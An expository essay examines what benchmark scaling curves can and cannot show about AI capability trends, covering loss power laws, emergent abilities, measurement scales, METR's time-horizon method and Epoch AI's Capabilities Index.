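# Benchmark scaling curves as evidence about AI capability trends

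## Benchmark curves and the claims they are used to support

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. MMLU, for example, consists of exam-like multiple-choice questions on 57 academic subjects, and a system's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Random guessing earns 25 percent. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) reported 60.0 percent for Gopher and 67.6 percent for Chinchilla, two DeepMind language models.

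A scaling curve plots benchmark performance against a measure of scale or against release date. The usual measure of scale is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers usually estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training run, then by six. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) is the source of this rule. The six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly 6 × 10^23 operations.

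Researchers use benchmark curves to test theories of how capability grows, judge whether progress is speeding up, and make forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list trend extrapolation among the main forecasting methods, along with expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute growth. They also warn that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, when scores bunch near the maximum and no longer show which systems are better.

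An anchor is an observed curve that ties a claim about capability growth to data. For example, the claim that AI progress is speeding up is too vague for others to check until the person making it names a curve whose slope rose.

### Three designs

Two scaling curves can have the same vertical axis but plot very different collections of models. The important difference is how much changes besides scale between the models on the left of a curve and those on the right.

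In a controlled series, one group trains models of different sizes with the same recipe and plots their performance against compute. Kaplan and colleagues did this with models from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, nearly all trained on one collection of web text. Little except scale varies, but each model also needs training settings, such as how much to adjust it at each step, and the best settings differ from size to size. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted curves to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many settings they tried at each size. They saw no curve with 4 tries per size, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Small models were also more sensitive to their settings: about 8 percent of random settings came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, against 28 percent at 134 million. A group that gives every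 size the same small amount of tuning therefore probably understates the performance of its small models most, which makes the curve too steep.

Controlled series are expensive, and most published model families contain only three to five sizes. The alternative is to plot published models from many developers against compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) uses 77 models from 21 families. Within a family, general capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. The lines differed between families because some developers get more capability from the same compute than others.

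In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analyzed the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU. They divided the variation in scores into parts due to compute, release period (methods that the whole field shares) and developer, plus a remainder specific to each model. Compute accounted for only 32 percent of the variation. Ten times more compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate) by 0.79, enough to take a model from 50 percent to about 69. Matching a late-2024 score in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times the compute. Even after allowing for developer and period, they found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than models at the 10th. By their estimate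 of the effect of compute, that gap is equivalent to a move from 50 to about 78 percent. A plot of published models' scores against compute therefore mixes the effect of scale with those of data quality, shared know-how, company know-how and specialization, and compute figures are missing for many commercial models.

A frontier curve plots benchmark scores against release date instead of compute, and includes only models that were the best available when released. Much of its appeal is that anyone can draw one without knowing how a company trained its model. But release date doesn't measure scale, and between one record and the next, compute and budgets grow, methods improve, and the developer often changes. Mertens and colleagues found that the training compute of the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period they studied, and they attribute most of the performance at the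 frontier to compute. They could not have learned this from release dates alone. The curve is also shaped by selection, since it omits any model that fell short of the record, however much that model cost to train.

### The power law for training loss

The best-known scaling curves plot training loss, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, rather than a benchmark score. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Lower is better, and a loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in ten.

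As compute grows, loss tends to follow a power law:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b)

In the equation L(C) = E + a·C^(−b), L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C. E is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The positive number a sets the size of the loss above E, and the positive exponent b sets how fast that excess shrinks as compute grows. Subtracting E from both sides and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log a − b·log C, so the excess loss plotted against compute on logarithmic axes is a straight line with slope −b.

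For real values, take *Chinchilla Scaling* by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), who refitted the data of Hoffmann and colleagues. Their equation has one term for parameters, falling with exponent 0.3478, and one for training tokens, falling with exponent 0.3658. If a developer always splits the budget between the two in the best way, both terms fall at the same rate in compute, and b is the product of the two exponents divided by their sum, or 0.178. In rounded form the curve is

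L(C) = 1.82 + 2,670·C^(−0.178)

At 10^21 operations the loss is 2.31, which is 0.49 above the floor. At 10^22 it is 2.14, or 0.32 above the floor. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining excess, so later increases lower the loss by less, and the step from 10^23 to 10^24 lowers it by only 0.07. At 10^24 the loss is 1.96, and the typical probability of the correct token has risen from about 10 percent at 10^21 to about 14 percent.

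Kaplan and colleagues had established the pattern in 2020. Their version had no floor, although they expected the curve to level off eventually because text is never fully predictable. Their exponent for compute was 0.050, which means that ten times as much compute cut the total loss by about 11 percent. They also recommended putting most of any increase in the compute budget into bigger models and little into more training text.

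Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind later revised that advice. They trained over 400 models, many of them much larger than those Kaplan and colleagues had used, and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of one fixed schedule for shrinking the adjustment steps, whatever the length of the run, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. To test the new rule, they built Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every evaluation, including MMLU, where it led by 7.6 points.

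Besiroglu and colleagues found that one of the three published Chinchilla fits implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter and the other two methods agreed with that ratio. The fitting program had stopped too early. When they refit the curve to points read off a published figure, the result agreed with the other two methods.

Calling the scaling formula a "law" overstates how firmly it is established. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, calls it a local empirical model because its slope can differ between experimental regimes. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) goes further, allowing that the functional form itself may be an artifact of how people fit it. Neither disputes the broad regularity.

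### Loss is not task performance

Developers can plan a training run around loss, but users want to know whether the model can solve a problem or fix a program. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would improve results on such tasks, and remarked that a smooth average can hide abrupt changes.

Benchmark performance often does not improve smoothly as loss falls. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement with falling loss on only 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped about, showed no trend, or sat near chance before a sudden climb. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the same contrast and suggests that one reason is that a single loss figure averages the model's predictions over all kinds of tokens,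 which hides changes in particular tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher but scored 32 percent on college mathematics, compared with Gopher's 37 percent.

The link between loss and capability is tighter when models are trained on the same text. According to earlier work that Lourie and colleagues rely on in their 2026 experiments, such models have roughly equal capabilities when their losses are equal, even if their architectures differ. Frontier models from rival companies are trained on different text, so the loss power law does not guarantee the shape of their benchmark curve, and the curve is a separate kind of evidence.

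### Six claims

People use benchmark curves to support claims of very different strength. From weaker to stronger, they are:

1. Model A is better than model B. This needs two scores on the same test.
2. Progress has a certain rate. Now there must be a series of models, and a vertical scale on which a step of a given size means the same thing at the bottom and at the top.
3. The rate has changed. This compares two slopes, each with its own uncertainty.
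4. Performance will reach a certain level by a certain date. Here the curve runs on past the last observation.
5. A certain cause produced the change. The claim is about what would have happened without that cause, and no point on the curve shows it.
6. The gain holds in real work. This leaves the benchmark behind and concerns tasks that nobody wrote as test items.

The claims are ordered by how much each adds to the bare scores. Someone can support a later claim without establishing all the earlier ones. For example, they could have good evidence from workplaces for the last claim while knowing nothing about causes.

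### From the first claim to the last on one chart

A chart from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows how short the distance can feel. Its vertical axis is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale for model ability that the group estimates from scores on many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, gives the motive: any one benchmark offers only a narrow picture. The horizontal axis is release date. Epoch AI sums the chart up in one sentence: since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. (Reasoning models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer.)

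OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, has an ECI of 136.6, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has an ECI of 162.5. Their 90 percent intervals are far apart, so the later model is better on this scale. Joining the record scores between them gives a rate of 14 points a year. Compared with the other rate of 6 points a year, progress seems to have more than doubled in speed, but the lower rate comes from a different group of models. That group runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and overlaps with the reasoning models for several months.

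Extending the line from Claude Fable 5 at 14 points a year then gives a forecast of about 168 for early November 2026. The actual record that month was 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described it as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. A reader may well take that to mean that progress has accelerated further. The caption's phrase "following the introduction of the first reasoning models" gives a date, but readers can easily take it as an explanation too.

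AI models may not be getting better at people's jobs at the accelerating pace that benchmark curves show. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six, which included the two models at the top of the ECI, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

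## What the vertical axis measures

A rate of 14 ECI points a year means little unless the reader knows what one point represents. The same is true of rates measured in exam percentages or hours of human work.

An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal because the runner in second place could be a second or a minute behind the winner. On an interval scale, equal differences in value represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so a value twice as large represents twice as much of the quantity. Four hours is twice as long as two hours, but 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10.

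Ranking two models takes only an ordinal scale, but any claim about the rate of progress needs at least an interval scale.

### One set of results on three scales

Suppose three models, released a year apart, solve 50, 73 and 88 percent of the tasks on a benchmark. The table also gives these results as odds (successes per failure) and as log-odds, using natural logarithms.

| Scale | First model | Second model | Third model |
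|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| Log-odds | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Odds | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 |

In percentage points, the gains are 23 and then 15, so progress is slowing. In log-odds, both gains are 1, so progress is steady. In odds, the gains are 1.7 and then 4.7, so progress is accelerating. Anyone can calculate each row from any other, and any of them could matter in practice. A company that pays for each finished task will look at the success rate. If an employee has to step in after every failure, the odds matter more, because they give the average number of successes between interruptions. A claim that progress is accelerating is therefore incomplete without the scale.

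A little calculus shows where the bend comes from. Let c be a model's true ability at a given time, and let the score be y = g(c), where g is some rising function. Then

y″ = g″(c)·(c′)² + g′(c)·c″

Two dashes stand for curvature in time (for g, curvature in c), and one dash stands for a rate. If ability grows steadily, c″ is zero and the second term vanishes, but the first term remains, so the score curve bends whenever g does. Converting ability into the percentage of questions answered correctly can cause this bend, while converting Celsius to Fahrenheit can't, because that conversion is a straight line and its g″ is zero.

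### Few scores have natural units

A benchmark percentage measures only the share of that benchmark's tasks that a model solves. Most people care about that share as an indicator of mathematical or programming ability. In 2026, critics of benchmark trend lines argued that nothing guarantees that equal gains in the percentage reflect equal gains in ability.

FrontierMath is a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, so a model that moves from 30 to 50 percent has solved 60 more of them. The same 20-point rise could mean that the model has become better at mathematics in general, or that it has picked up one technique that all 60 problems depended on. The people who build a benchmark also decide how many problems to write at each level of difficulty. If they write many at one level, a small gain in ability around that level produces a large gain in score. They have a motive to write more problems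 at the levels where current models differ, since a test on which all models score the same is of little use.

On this view, a benchmark can show that one model is probably better than another or that a model has reached some milestone, but not that a model is halfway to expert skill or that one release was a bigger advance than the previous one.

Combining many benchmarks cancels out their distortions only if those distortions are independent. Benchmark builders choose similar subjects and try to separate the same few leading models, so twenty benchmarks with the same trend may amount to only about three separate observations.

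Others would use the Elo rating system from chess, which turns results into a player's chances of winning. Researchers can treat every test as a contest between models and calculate the odds that one beats another. Those odds have a real unit, but it measures winning rather than ability. If one student gets six out of ten questions right and another gets four, the first student's odds of a correct answer are 2.25 times the second's, but hardly anyone would conclude that the first student is 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

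Universities and employers have long used exam percentages to select people, with reasonable success. This is a more practical defense, but selection mostly uses the order of the candidates, so it doesn't require the gap between 60 and 70 to equal the gap between 80 and 90.

Forecasters have a better excuse for ignoring the problem. If a score has followed a straight line on some scale for years, extending the line is a sensible way to predict next year's score, whatever the units mean. Predicting ability or its effects requires a further argument about how the score relates to them.

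The critics are more comfortable with measures whose units people already use outside the test, such as the time an AI tool saves a worker or the profit an AI agent earns. These measures are harder to collect, which is one reason percentages remain so common.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Suppose that a task has L steps and that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The scorer gives credit only when the whole answer is correct. The model's exact-match accuracy is then p^L. For a task with ten steps, the results are:

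| Success rate per step | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 100% |

The skill in the top row grows by the same amount each time. Giving a tenth of a mark for each correct step would produce a straight line. Under exact match, the first improvement adds about 2 percentage points to the score and the last adds 65.

A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 of these tasks, a model with p = 0.6 solves 0.6 tasks on average and has a 55 percent chance of solving none. A model that gets most of the individual steps right can therefore score zero and appear completely unable to do the tasks.

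Exact match is a reasonable metric, because a person who needs a ten-digit number can't use one with nine correct digits. For that person, the model does become useful quite suddenly, but it is a mistake to conclude that the underlying skill appeared suddenly too.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 and 2023, researchers disagreed about how many of the jumps in published scaling curves were due to the scoring method. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on one set of arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, then improved quickly. Wei and colleagues recognized that exact-match scoring could hide gradual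 gains, but they doubted that this fully explained the jumps, because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an answer.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes apparent jumps in ability to the choice of scoring rule. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives full credit when the model puts the highest probability on the right option and no credit otherwise. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, the jump became a smooth improvement. With a larger set of problems, even the small models did better than chance. The researchers also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing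 harsh enough scoring rules.

Later work supported parts of both positions. Ruan and colleagues found that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against a general measure of capability, and that weaker models' results were enough to predict the curve. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reported tasks on which models stayed at chance until their training loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained under scoring rules that give partial credit.

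Schaeffer and colleagues showed in 2024 that a multiple-choice score depends on how much probability the model gives to each wrong option as well as to the right one, and that the probabilities of particular wrong options are hard to predict from scale. So a jump in scores is weak evidence of a jump in ability. Rescoring the same answers with partial credit is an easy check, and some jumps remain after it.

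### Building a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI systems in units of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) defines the 50 percent time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI system works.

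METR begins with a set of tasks, which it expanded from 170 to 228 in January 2026 (METR, 2026). The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The shortest take a second or so, and none takes more than 30 hours. Most are problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and a program that checks the result.

Skilled professionals then make timed attempts at the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. These contractors are new to each project, and METR thinks their times probably overstate how long an expert needs.

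Many human completion times are based on little data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically has about four human attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid timing and used an expert's value instead. Leaving out failed attempts also skews the average, because people who would have needed very long often give up. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

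Next, METR runs each AI system on each task, usually six to eight times, and a program marks every run as a success or a failure. METR then fits a curve to the results of each system separately:

log-odds of success = β·(log h − log t)

Here t is the time a task takes a human. The fitting program finds the values of h and β that best match the system's successes and failures. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and the success rate is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

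A success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1. Setting the log-odds to log 4 and solving for t gives the 80 percent horizon:

t₈₀ = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80 percent horizon is 1 hour 11 minutes, about a tenth of the 50 percent horizon. That is roughly what METR's curve gives for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026. If β were 1, the 80 percent horizon would be 3 hours.

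A 50 percent success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and a model may always succeed at some of them and always fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The formula also does not describe how a model solves problems. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of mathematical programming puzzles, treats the logistic curve as a convenient form. A curve in which success decays exponentially with human time gave much the same ranking of models and similar horizons. The method works well only if human time predicts how hard a task is for AI systems, and METR found only a weak relationship between the two in video understanding.

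### Hours or doublings

AI capability isn't necessarily proportional to hours, even though time in hours is a ratio scale. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. That update added 426 minutes, more than all previous AI research had added. Measured in doublings, it was an ordinary step of 1.3, while the increase from GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes to that of Opus 4.5 was 6.2.

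METR's formula uses the logarithm of time, so each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task. Critics of the hours scale argue that the time people need seems to grow exponentially with difficulty, so linear growth in ability would produce exponential growth in hours. Defenders can answer that employers pay for work by the hour, so hours are a reasonable scale for economic value even if they are a poor one for ability.

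The choice of scale also affects which tasks seem to show the fastest improvement. Suppose that a system's horizon grows from 4 minutes to 32 minutes and then to 256 minutes, with β at 0.6. Its success rate rises from 35 to 65 to 87 percent on 11-minute tasks, and from 5 to 16 to 41 percent on eight-hour tasks. The horizon grows eightfold in both steps, but the success rate rises more on the 11-minute tasks in the first step and more on the eight-hour tasks in the second.

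*CurveShift* (2026) compares a similar pattern in METR's data with the dispute over emergent abilities. After reasoning models arrived, success rates rose fastest on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes. A statistical model that assumed a single rising ability also predicted the fastest gains in that range and underestimated progress only on the hardest tasks.

### How much a horizon depends on the analysis

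Alexander Barry of METR repeated the analysis in March 2026 with different assumptions. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. Its horizon was therefore closest to the length of the longest tasks in the set, where there is the least data to constrain the curve.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 12 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 hours |
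| One slope β shared by all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Corrected for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

The 9-hour figure is surprising because crediting the model with tasks it had failed shortened its horizon. With a 12-hour horizon and β at 1, the formula gives a 99.9 percent chance of success on a one-minute task. Even a few failures on very easy tasks are so unlikely under a steep curve that they make the fitted curve shallower, and it crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. When Barry removed those failures, the curve steepened. The 50 percent horizon fell, while the 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours.

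Fitting a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's standard method, which is a reason to prefer the shorter estimate. The private-task result has a different cause. Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of public tasks in AI research engineering, including one that its predecessor had failed every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Barry took the result as a sign of how much a few tasks can move a horizon.

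Barry also estimated that about 80 percent of individual human attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80 percent of the expert guesses fell within a factor of four. The longest times on such a list are probably too long, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. This tends to inflate the horizons of the best models. The correction in the table is rough, and Barry couldn't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60 percent.

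All these alternatives fall within METR's margin of error. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Much of that uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the same task set.

The 80 percent horizon is less reliable, since analysts disagree even about the direction of the error. Barry's alternative curves raised it by up to 100 percent for recent models. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's figures are about ten times too high because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and hard ones lower the 80 percent horizon more than easy ones raise it. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) describes the 80 percent horizon as "kind of an afterthought/robustness check". It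 is too uncertain to quote as the length of task that a model can do reliably.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) included the uncertainty in human completion times in its final results, which widened the time horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The horizon's doubling time, however, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

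Arithmetic explains most of that difference. If every human time is too long by a factor k, every horizon is too long by the same factor. On a logarithmic axis, this adds log k to every point and doesn't change the slope of the line. The slope would change if k varied with task length. For example, if METR used stronger people for harder tasks, it would understate the long times more than the short ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

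### Equal multiples are not always equal steps

Even on a logarithmic axis, METR's method assumes that a tenfold increase in human time always adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight-line relationship with

log-odds of success = α − β·f(log t)

In this equation, α is the AI system's ability, and f converts human time into difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian modeled f as a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. They required only that f never fall as tasks get longer, and otherwise fitted its shape to the data.

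The resulting curve is close to a straight line over most of its range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that band are about equally hard for AI systems, whatever their length. A system with a 3-minute horizon therefore needs only a small improvement to reach 30 minutes, but the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, is much harder.

The new model predicted success on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the new horizon estimates for some of those systems fell outside METR's original 95 percent intervals. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest systems.

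Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the abilities α, stretched and shifted to fit METR's chart. These abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of the length of task a system can do. It is probably better to measure the size of an advance by ability in log-odds, and to use hours only for questions about particular lengths of work.

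Nobody knows whether f stays straight beyond 30 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's next round of measurements, published in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans far longer. Longer tasks make it easier to distinguish the strongest models, but another flat or steep stretch in f could distort the distances between them.

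### How the ECI puts models and benchmarks on one scale

Epoch AI's index applies the statistics of exam scoring to whole benchmarks. Each model has an ability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The method can compare models that never took the same test. Suppose α is 1 on two benchmarks, and an old model scores 27 percent on the easier one while a newer model scores 73 percent. In log-odds those scores are −1 and 1, so the newer model is 2 units ahead. On the harder benchmark, the newer model scores 27 percent and the newest model scores 73 percent, so the newest is another 2 units ahead, or 4 units above the old one. The harder benchmark is 2 units more difficult than the easier one, so the old model would score about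 5 percent on it.

Epoch AI does this for roughly 200 models and 50 benchmarks at once, using a program to search for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. Most models have results on only a minority of the benchmarks, so comparisons between distant models can rest on little data. The slopes also affect the estimated gaps between models. If α were 2 on the hard benchmark, the newest model's lead over the middle one would shrink from 2 units to 1.

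The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. The predicted scores stay the same if we add 100 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. GPT-5 was at 2.7 on an early version of the scale and is at 150 on the current one. It is therefore meaningless to call a model with 150 points twice as capable as one with 75. Gains can still be compared, because a gain of 14 points a year is 2.3 times as fast as one of 6 points a year, and that ratio is the same on both versions.

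Claims about capability trends hold only if the intervals between models are right, and those depend on the formula used to fit the scores. Epoch AI assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched to fit each benchmark. Other S-shaped curves could fit the scores about as well. They would keep the models in nearly the same order but change some of the distances between them.

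The mix of benchmarks can also change what the index measures. If most of the new, difficult benchmarks are about programming, a model that is unusually good at programming will score higher than it would with a different mix.

Nguyen and Fithian observe that the ECI can combine many benchmarks because it doesn't tie ability to an outside quantity such as human time, but this also makes its points harder to interpret. The ECI and the time horizon still rank models in a fairly similar order, and ECI scores rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the time horizon. A series of models that climbs steadily in ECI points will therefore curve steeply upward on a chart of hours, even though both charts show the same progress.

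## Deriving a predicted curve from a theory

METR's logistic curve and Epoch AI's S-shaped curves summarize test results without explaining them. A theory of capability growth predicts a curve from premises about how AI systems fail, learn or improve. Testing that prediction also requires knowing which quantities go on the axes.

### A constant risk of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an AI agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counting in the minutes a human would need. The idea is that a task is a chain of subtasks, that the agent has to get all of them right, and that its risk doesn't depend on how far it has come. Doubling the length of a task then squares the success rate:

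success rate = 2^(−t/h)

As in METR's formula, t is human time and h is the 50 percent horizon, which here works like the half-life of a radioactive material. The theory predicts the curve of success rate against human time, with little room for adjustment. Setting the success rate to 0.8 gives t = h·log₂(1.25), so the 80 percent horizon should be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon. A clearly different ratio would count against the theory.

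If the risk is constant, a model's 80 percent horizon should be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. METR originally put GPT-5's 50 percent horizon at 137 minutes, so the predicted 80 percent horizon is 44 minutes, but METR's figure was about 25. *tdko's shortform*, a forum thread that follows METR's results, gives a 95 percent interval of 8 to 65 minutes for the 80 percent horizon, so GPT-5 alone doesn't rule the theory out. But the theory also predicts 80 percent horizons that are too long for other models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons.

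This test is limited because METR reads both horizons off one fitted logistic curve. GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 therefore just restates the curve's slope β, which was about 0.8. The 80 percent horizon is not a separate measurement of how GPT-5 does on short tasks, and METR points out that better results on long tasks can even lower it. The horizons also depend on the task set. With the larger set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-5's 50 percent horizon rose to 214 minutes, which would move the predicted 80 percent horizon to 69 minutes.

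It is better to fit the exponential curve to the success rates themselves. Ord did this by eye on METR's charts and judged that it fit about as well as METR's curve, with one fewer parameter. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* fit the curve more formally. For each of 22 AI configurations, it sorted the puzzles into six groups by human time and plotted the logarithm of the success rate against that time. If the risk is constant, the points should fall on a straight line that starts at 100 percent. R², a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, had a median of 0.92 and ranged from 0.47 for GPT-5.1 to 0.99 for GPT-5.4.

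This is moderate support at best. Six points on any steadily falling curve tend to lie fairly close to a line, and the analysis had to drop groups with no successes, because zero has no logarithm. Project Euler puzzles also often depend on one mathematical insight, so they are not a natural example of a long chain of subtasks.

Gus Hamilton tried a more flexible alternative, the Weibull curve, which is a standard tool for studying how long things survive:

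success rate = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's curve. The risk of failure falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6. The estimate for humans was 0.37. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the constant-risk hypothesis. With κ at 0.6, GPT-5's 80 percent horizon should be about 21 minutes, which is much closer to METR's 25 than the constant-risk prediction was.

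The Weibull curve fits METR's data about as well as the logistic curve does, but according to Ord, its 99 percent horizon is only a twentieth as long. The choice of curve therefore matters a great deal to anyone who needs a reliable agent.

### Skills learned one at a time

Training loss falls smoothly as models grow, even though particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. Michaud, Liu, Girit and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory that accounts for both. They assume that a language model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, each either learned or not, and that models learn the most frequently used skills first. They also assume that the share of text that uses the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−(1+α)), where α > 0.

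A model that has learned the first n skills still does badly on text that needs any of the others. The shares of those remaining skills add up to a total roughly proportional to n^(−α), so the excess loss is a power law in the number of skills learned, made up of thousands of steps too small to see. If α is 0.35, doubling the number of skills learned removes about a fifth of the excess loss.

Nobody can count a model's skills directly, so the theory needs further assumptions to predict how loss changes with something measurable. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, loss falls as a power of the parameter count, with exponent α. If a model needs to see some minimum number of examples of a skill to learn it, rare skills take disproportionately more text. The number of skills learned, n, then grows only as the amount of text to the power 1/(1+α), so loss falls with text with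 exponent α/(1+α), which is always smaller than the exponent for parameters.

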